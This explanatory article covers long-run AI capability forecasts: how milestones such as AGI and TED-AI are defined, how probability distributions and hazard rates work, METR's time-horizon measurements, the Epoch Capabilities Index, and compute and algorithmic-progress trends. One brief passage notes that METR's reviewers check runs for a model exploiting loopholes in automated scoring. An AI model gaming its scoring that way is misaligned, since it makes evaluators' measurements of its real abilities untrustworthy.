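# Long-run AI forecasts: how fast capabilities may advance, where they may level off, and how the predictions are argued

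## What an AI timeline predicts and how it is stated

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing all of an AI company's programming or outperforming people at nearly every desk job. AI researchers, companies, forecasting platforms and independent research groups publish such forecasts, with dates ranging from next year to after 2100. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about how AI will develop, and partly because they use the same word for different milestones, attach different conditions to their dates, or reduce a wide range of possibilities to a single year.

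### Milestones, from coding to superintelligence

The best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. It has no agreed definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Wikipedia defines it as AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, used both definitions to assess a claim that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was already AGI. She thought the model met neither, because it could not yet do some useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

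Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Hikers in the valley can talk sensibly about being inside the cloud and can prepare for it. Once the haze thickens around them, they will struggle to say exactly when they entered it. The vagueness of the term "AGI" did little harm when AGI looked forty years off, but it does more when AGI is forecast for next year.

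The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments), wrote a stricter test to deal with this. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

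The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has mostly stopped using the word. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead tracks a series of narrower milestones. An Automated Coder can replace a company's whole programming staff. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher can do the same and also has the "research taste" of the best human researcher, which is the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work.

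The project sets a higher threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which must exceed the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. If the best people in a field were four standard deviations above its median professional, ASI would have to be eight standard deviations above the best people.

Academic surveys mostly use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers, defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Read literally, the definition includes tasks such as plumbing and surgery.

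| Milestone | Level the AI must reach | Range of work | Limit on cost or computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company's human coders, working without AI | Coding at that company | 5% of the company's computing |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A research staff all as skilled as its best member | AI research, coding included | A further 1% for research choices |
| AGI (expert panel's test) | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the cost of human labour |
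| TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks; in the model's test, 95% of US remote jobs | Half of US AI computing must suffice for any tenth of those jobs |
| HLMI | Better than human workers | Every task, physical work included | Cheaper than human workers |
| ASI | Far above the best humans, by the twofold gap | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None beyond a large technology company's resources |

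The table runs roughly from least to most demanding, though only the AI Futures Project's own four milestones have a definite order. HLMI is hard to place because it covers physical work, which TED-AI leaves out, but its definition does not say that the human workers the AI must beat are the best in their fields.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defines HLMI differently, as *human*-level machine intelligence, which machines reach when they collectively outdo the median paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This threshold is easier to meet, so a difference between the two surveys' dates may reflect only the change in definition, not a change of opinion.

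The wording of a question can change the forecast date by decades. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but gave full automation of all occupations a 50% chance only by 2116. HLMI is defined by tasks, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found a similar gap, with 45 years for HLMI and 122 for full automation of labour.

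These milestones all concern what an AI system can do, but some forecasters are timing other events. The commentator Zvi lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including the first large effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events. The lag between a capability and its effects could be long. In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord likens a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who would still be applying for entry-level jobs. He estimates that the system would take anywhere from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

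### What a single date leaves out

A complete timeline is a probability distribution that assigns some chance to every year and some chance to "never". The table below shows an invented example for an unspecified milestone.

| Period from today | Chance of arrival in the period | Running total | Average hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 30% | 30% | about 7% |
| Years 6–10 | 20% | 50% | about 6.5% |
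| Years 11–20 | 20% | 70% | about 5% |
| Year 21 to 2100 | 18% | 88% | under 2% |
| After 2100 | 2% | 90% | – |
| Never | 10% | – | – |

The running total gives a 30% chance of arrival within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 70% within 20. The median is the date by which the total reaches 50%, here 10 years away. A newspaper would report this forecast as "AI in ten years", which leaves out the 30% chance of arrival within 5 years and the 30% chance of no arrival within 20. The forecast also gives a 12% chance that AI will not arrive by 2100, which includes a 10% chance that it never will.

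Real forecasts have the same skewed shape, with a peak in the near future and a long tail. Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely single year (the mode) for AI at the level of top experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord objects that a listener who hears "four years" takes it to mean three to five.

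The title of *AI 2027* caused confusion between the median and the mode of a forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 before the scenario came out, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his mode, the year he considered most likely.

A group's median forecast need not match the date that the middle respondent would name. In the 2023 survey, 2047 is the year in which the average of all the respondents' distributions reaches 50%, and a few hundred distributions with very long tails can pull that year later.

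The hazard rate is the chance that the milestone arrives in a given period if it has not arrived before. It equals the probability of arrival in that period divided by the probability left at the period's start. Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term: 28% for what remained of the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. When the next term begins, 72% of the probability is left, so the hazard rate for that term is 35 out of 72, or 49%. For the term after that, it is 13 out of 37, or 35%.

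So the hazard rises and then falls. It falls once a long delay would lead a forecaster to suspect an obstacle that the forecast had underrated. Ord reasons this way when he argues that if scaling up today's methods has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may need something more than better algorithms.

### Forecasts with an "if" attached

Many published dates hold only under a condition, which other people tend to leave out when they quote the date. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary notes implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had been assuming that they did not. Its forecasts now describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

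To turn a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown into an unconditional one, a reader has to add a view about politics. Suppose the invented distribution's 50% chance within ten years assumes no slowdown, that a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, and that the milestone would then have only a 20% chance of arriving in the ten years. The overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. Ord counts forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" among the common errors in this field. That seems a little harsh on forecasters who state the condition, since a policymaker deciding whether to slow AI down needs the figure for what happens without a slowdown.

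The condition "if it happens by 2100" removes every future in which the milestone comes later or never, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. In the invented distribution, 88% of the probability falls before 2100, so the conditional median is the date by which the running total reaches half of that, 44%. That date falls in the ninth year, a little before the plain median. The gap between the two medians widens as a forecaster puts more probability on "never", and a conditional median can make forecasters seem confident even when they doubt that the milestone will be reached at all.

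### Compute, scaling laws and better algorithms

Most attempts to derive a date from evidence start with the inputs to AI, such as training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. A scaling law is an observed relationship between an input and performance, in which performance improves by a predictable amount each time developers multiply the input by the same factor.

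The AI Futures Project builds a simple scaling law into its model. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, and assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. A hundredfold increase therefore adds twice as many. To raise the score at a steady rate through training compute alone, developers must multiply their compute by the same factor each year. If they instead add the same amount each year, the score rises more and more slowly, even though the scaling law still holds.

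Developers also find better methods. Algorithmic progress is improvement that gives the same capability for less compute, and forecasters combine the two in one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms since a reference date

If a company trains its new model with four times the compute of the old one, using methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute has risen twelvefold.

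The formula depends on how capability is measured. If a new method needs a third of the compute "for the same capability" on one measure, a different measure could give a different ratio. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, and also calls the idea that a single number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". In August it made ECI, rather than effective compute, the default on its website. The formula also doesn't show how much effective compute a given milestone needs, so forecasters have to estimate that separately.

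### Pace, date and ceiling

People arguing about AI timelines often conflate three questions: how fast capability is rising, when it will pass a given milestone, and at what level it will stop rising.

A study can measure the pace of AI progress without predicting a date for AGI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted competing curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of them. Someone can accept that result and still expect AGI late, because a trend line does not show how far away the milestone is. Ord makes this point about benchmarks, where AI systems keep going from weak scores to near-perfect ones. There may be one more layer of ability to master beyond the current tests, or ten more.

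If AI capabilities level off below a milestone, AI never reaches it, but a ceiling well above the milestone hardly affects the date. The AI Futures Project's simulations include an upper limit on intelligence, and the project reports that this limit usually makes little difference to how soon a run reaches ASI. Some runs go from Superhuman AI Researcher to ASI in months, while in others the acceleration fades and ASI has to wait for more computing power. A forecaster may therefore expect AI to automate its own research soon and still doubt that it will advance much further for some time.

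### Two forecasts from 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's November position that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive during 2027 and that TED-AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May, and the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. On the condition that AGI does arrive by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050.

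The panel's forecast is later still without its condition. Multiplying the chance that the condition holds by the conditional forecast gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and an overall median in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they treat the medians of two separate questions as one person's beliefs.

The difference in milestones does not explain the gap. A Superhuman AI Researcher is narrower than AGI and could well come earlier, but TED-AI is harder than the panel's AGI because it has to match top experts, not just beat the 90th-percentile professional. The AI Futures Project still expects TED-AI decades sooner than the panel expects AGI. The panel's limit on cost may account for some of this, as may its rule that AGI counts only once a majority of panellists agree that it exists. The panel also answered about six months earlier, before the evaluation organisation METR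 published the estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress that Lifland and colleagues name as the biggest single reason for their change of view.

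## Extending the trend in what AI systems can do

Several of the shortest AI timelines come from extending the trend on a single chart. The evaluation organisation METR compares AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The best models' time horizon grew from a few minutes in March 2023 to about a working week in autumn 2026. If growth continued at a similar pace, it would reach a working month in 2027 and a working year in 2028. Those dates depend on how well METR can measure long tasks and on which curve a forecaster fits to the data. They also assume that progress on METR's tasks carries over to the work people do in practice.

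### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how hard each task is, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task that takes one person an hour and another person four hours therefore counts as a two-hour task. The professionals work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, the fields most of the tasks come from, and have about five years' experience on average. METR then runs each AI model on every task six times. Software scores the attempts, and human reviewers check suspicious runs in case the model exploited a loophole in the scoring.

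METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve is S-shaped, and it falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It can be written as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(H / L)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length L, H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls away. When L equals H, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

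The two horizons can be far apart. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope, β, of about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. On that curve, the model would complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 31% of 19-hour tasks. Its 95% horizon would be about two minutes, and its 99% horizon about seven seconds.

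The seven-second figure deserves little weight. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls 50% a low bar and sees the lack of data at 95% or 99%, the level of reliability that many jobs require, as a gap in the evidence.

The term "time horizon" is also easy to misread. It describes how difficult a task is, not how long an AI agent takes, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems also do not make a thousand-hour task, because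 a thousand people could split them up. METR's idea of a long task is work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### The series since GPT-4

The table gives 50% horizons for some of the leading models since 2023. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from METR's website, as quoted by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

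| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
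| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering recent models' values by up to 20%, so the later January figures are slightly too high. The error is small compared with the overall growth. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours took three years and amounts to about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

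METR's own doubling times range from three months to more than six, depending on the starting date. Across the whole series since 2019, the horizon doubled every 196 days, which METR announced in 2025 as "seven months". It doubled every 131 days when only models since 2023 are counted, and every 89 days when only models since 2024 are. Over a year, an 89-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by 17, while a 196-day doubling time multiplies it by less than four.

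The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. METR's earlier, smaller set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new set lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones, cutting one GPT-4 version's horizon by 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The estimated rate of progress since 2023 rose by about a fifth, although the models themselves had not changed.

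METR replaced this set in November 2026 with a new one that includes some tasks that would take people far longer than anything in the old set (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

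### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its length after time t is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time. Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in mid-March 2026. A horizon of 32 hours then takes one doubling and 64 hours takes two. A working month of 167 hours is about ten times the starting value and takes 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times the starting value and takes 7.0.

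| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | Late April 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |

The starting value matters much less than the doubling time. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, every date comes three to seven months (one doubling) earlier. A forecast for 80% success instead of 50% starts from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about four hours, which adds two doublings, or eight months on the middle row.

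The November results allow a rough check. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then it had doubled 1.3 times from 16 hours in about six months, which implies a doubling time of four and a half months. This fits the middle row of the table much better than the bottom one. The comparison is loose because the 16-hour figure was a minimum and the tasks changed between the two measurements.

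### Three curves through the same points

A constant doubling time assumes exponential growth. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted the data on models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either. METR rejected the logistic S-curve, which starts out like an exponential and then flattens, because it saw no sign of slowing. It also said that fitting an S-curve to its early part alone is unreliable, because tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

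For the same reason, the data cannot rule out a ceiling. Here are three invented curves that all pass through 16 hours today. The first doubles every four months. In the second, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The third begins like the first but levels off at 160 hours.

| Curve | A year ago | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
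| Exponential | 2.0 hours | 16 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Accelerating | 2.8 hours | 16 hours | 167 hours | About 6,600 hours |
| S-curve | 2.2 hours | 16 hours | 75 hours | 140 hours |

A year ago the three curves were less than an hour apart. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from two to eight hours, so a measurement that imprecise could not have distinguished them. Two years from now the highest curve is nearly fifty times the lowest. The accelerating curve becomes infinite 40 months from today, because its ever-shorter doubling times add up to a finite total (4 months ÷ 0.1 = 40 months).

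METR compared the curves before most of the recent speed-up. Its doubling time is 196 days over the full series but 89 days since 2024. Either an accelerating curve or an exponential that became steeper once, in 2024, would produce this shortening, but only the accelerating curve implies that the next doubling will be faster still. To choose between them, a forecaster needs a reason from outside the chart, such as AI speeding up AI research or a limit on how fast companies can add computing power.

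### Few long tasks and wide margins

The January set of 228 tasks contained only 31 that METR expected to take a person eight hours or more. People had completed just five of those 31 under timed conditions, and experts estimated the times for the other 26. Recent models fall in this range, so their measurements depend on a small number of tasks, most of which have only estimated times.

METR also needs failures to place the upper end of the curve, and a model that solves nearly every task produces too few of them. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. The November report of a 3.6-month doubling time makes an artefact less likely, though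 METR wrote in the title of that update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Training could also distort the trend. *How to game the METR plot* observes that the earlier set had only 14 tasks in a crucial range of a few hours. Published descriptions showed that most of these were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning engineering. A company could raise its models' horizon by training them on similar problems, and companies want to improve those skills anyway. The horizon would then rise faster than general ability without anyone cheating.

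Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects to the contrived tasks and to the small, biased sample of human testers. The sample is atypical, since most of METR's testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But an unrepresentative sample would mainly shift the whole scale. If the testers took twice as long as the right comparison group on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, and the doubling time would stay the same. This bias would change the trend only if it differed between short and long tasks.

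Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, and found that this assumption does not hold. Difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but it climbs steadily outside that range. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

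Leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and o1, which reached about 40 minutes in December 2024. The stretch therefore probably inflates the growth rates that METR measures from 2023 or 2024. It can't explain all of the speed-up, because the horizon kept growing quickly beyond it. The horizon rose from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.3 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months.

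### The Epoch Capabilities Index and saturated benchmarks

METR designed the time horizon partly to avoid saturation, the point at which the best models score so high on a test that it no longer tells them apart. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why saturation makes forecasting hard. Models master a benchmark almost as soon as it appears, researchers write a harder one, and scores on the two are not comparable. A chart of speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have helped someone predict speech recognition in 2015, but not the rapid progress in reading comprehension that began after 2016.

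METR's own tasks then became too easy as well. In January 2026 it more than doubled the number of tasks that take experts eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR already described the expanded set as "nearly saturated". In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November, less than ten months after the expansion, it released the replacement.

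Saturation is poor evidence that AI has mastered the work a test is meant to represent. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. Saturation does mean that a forecaster who relies on one test will keep running out of data.

The ECI deals with this by linking many benchmarks. Epoch AI uses all the scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. Models scored on both an older benchmark and a harder one connect the two, so the scale can continue after the older benchmark stops being informative.

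The trend in this index became steeper in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Growth has been fairly steady since. A Russian trade-press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), compares Epoch AI's later estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024 with 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. METR found a sharper rise at Anthropic, whose internal index began to climb 1.9 times as fast after October 2025.

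Index points have no natural meaning, but forecasters can translate them into time horizons. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, 8 points a year means a doubling every seven or eight months, and 14 points means one about every four months. These are close to METR's older and newer doubling times, partly because the rule comes from models that METR had tested. The ECI's change of slope is still useful evidence that something sped up in 2024, because it does not depend on which long tasks METR added in January.

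The two measures can still give different results for the same model. Marcus notes that Mythos Preview, which was far ahead on METR's chart, was close to the existing trend on the broader ECI. He suspects that the techniques behind it work best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

### From tidy tasks to real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success. Its researchers once rated them for "messiness" on a 16-point scale, and Second Thoughts reports an average of 3.2, with no task above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

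This helps explain a puzzle Epoch AI raised when the best systems had a horizon of about an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still write their own. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knows the project might need far less time, and much of their value lies in knowing what the task should be.

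In one of METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Companies can use automatic checks to train models in coding and mathematics, but no such check exists for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to become clear. The time horizon on checkable tasks could therefore keep doubling while judgment improves at a different rate.

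### Naam's comparison with OpenAI and Google

Naam's essay came out on the same day as METR's update and uses evidence that earlier critics lacked. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* described how the company's researchers use AI agents and gave monthly success rates by task length. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced its Gemini Argon model, and OpenAI published an update in November.

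Naam concludes that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. By that measure, METR-style horizons converted from the companies' ECI scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario overshot by more than a hundredfold. METR and *AI 2027* had both expected some gap, perhaps up to tenfold, because an expert on a project works faster than a skilled outsider.

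He adjusted his figure for OpenAI in the AI's favour. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests, and the agents' tools sometimes fail, so he raised the success rates to allow for both. The adjustment matters a great deal at 80% success. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent needs 89% success on the others to reach 80% overall, and on a curve as shallow as OpenAI's, that would cut the measured horizon to about a third of what it would otherwise be.

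OpenAI's own data support the size of Naam's estimate. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two results, with each group placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, crosses 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's estimate is partly luck, since the 80% figure requires extrapolating well below two hours, but an 80% horizon of several hours looks very hard to reconcile with OpenAI's data. Google's chart may well support the 9-minute figure, but data from one period cannot show how fast the figure is growing.

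A company-wide average also hides large differences between types of task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users, so no single task length describes what OpenAI's agents can handle.

### A lower level or slower growth

The best reply to Naam is that time horizons can be shorter on real tasks and still grow just as fast. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, although the horizons differed greatly between them. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so if real tasks follow the same trend, they lag the benchmark by 20 months with a four-month doubling time, or by about three years with a seven-month one. That lag would push back the dates in most forecasts but wouldn't overturn them.

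Naam responds that real tasks do not follow the same trend. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's chart or *AI 2027* would predict. Second Thoughts had raised this possibility in 2025 with an analogy from manufacturing. Costs fall as production grows for both wind turbines and transistors, but much faster for transistors. AI may likewise improve at different speeds on different kinds of work.

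OpenAI's figures for March allow a partial test. That month, agents completed 23% of the two- to four-hour tasks and 13% of the four- to eight-hour tasks. Fitting the same kind of curve to both months gives these estimates.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

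The results give both sides some support. The length of real tasks that agents could complete with 50% success grew almost as fast as METR's benchmark suggests, but at 80% success it hardly grew, which is Naam's point. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks, which they had usually failed before. However, the fitted curve shows little progress toward making them reliable enough on short tasks that a researcher could stop checking their work.

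The 80% row, however, is sensitive to small changes in the data. If March's success rate on the longer tasks had been 12% instead of 13%, the March horizon would be 17 minutes, and there would be no growth. At 14% it would be 9 minutes, and the horizon would have doubled in about eight months. The same changes leave the 50% doubling time between four and six months. In a simpler comparison without a curve, agents did better on four- to eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on two- to four-hour tasks in March (23%), so at those modest success rates task length more than doubled in seven months.

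OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. The figures understate progress if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

METR's benchmark is a reason not to read too much into a few slow months. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models. A few months later, Mythos Preview reached about four hours at 80%, on a revised set of tasks. Reliability in real work might not catch up as easily, because some failures come from vague requests or from mistakes that go unnoticed until later, and making models better at well-specified tasks may do little to reduce those failures.

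The difference in doubling time affects the forecast date much more than the size of today's gap does. Going from 16-minute tasks to tasks that take a working month, at 80% success, requires 9.3 doublings. OpenAI's agents would get there in late 2029 if each doubling took four months, or around 2041 if each took 19 months.

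## Extending the trends in compute, spending and algorithms

The time-horizon chart shows how fast capability has grown, but not why the growth should continue. Many forecasters look for a reason in the inputs, which are computing power and better methods. If capability depends in a stable way on effective compute, which combines the two, then a forecast of effective compute is also a forecast of capability. Inputs are also easier to predict, because companies order chips and arrange power supplies years before using them for training, and their spending cannot outgrow the world economy forever. A forecast of inputs can therefore include a slowdown that does not appear in the capability trend.

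Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested whether capability follows compute in this way, using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share training methods and differ mainly in compute. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. Across a roughly ten-thousandfold range of compute, each tenfold increase multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8, and the slope was similar in both families. The trend flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute, and the fit improved when they corrected for the Llama models all having trained on the same text regardless of size. They do not consider two families decisive evidence.

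### What makes effective compute grow

The compute in a training run depends on how much the developer spends on chips, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. Adding better methods gives

effective compute = spending on chips × computing power per dollar × length of run × gain from algorithms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about 5x a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 3,000. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has grown 1.4x a year since 2020 and that a dollar buys 1.35x as much computing power each year. Together these account for growth of 1.9x a year, so spending on chips must have grown about 2.6x a year to make up the rest.

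Total spending on compute, which also includes serving models to customers, has grown a little faster than that. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the growth at 3x a year for OpenAI and 4x a year for Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The length of training runs will probably stop growing first. Chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts a very long run in January may end up with a worse model than one who starts a shorter run in June. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth it, and expects the largest runs to reach that length around May 2027.

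The 5x figure is least certain for the newest models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the leading companies' training runs have been scarce since early 2025. OpenAI's total computing power kept growing by about 4x a year through 2025, but a company can use new chips to run experiments or serve customers instead of training a bigger model.

### Three times a year or sixty

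Researchers disagree far more about how fast algorithms improve. The lowest central estimate in the table comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that estimate and gives its author's own best guess as 10x a year. The highest central estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

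| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed for the same capability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 1.9x–37x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Epoch AI author's guess | 10x | 2x–50x |
| MIRI, from the data | 16x or 60x, depending on the average | – |
| MIRI, expectation for the next year | 20x | 2x–200x |

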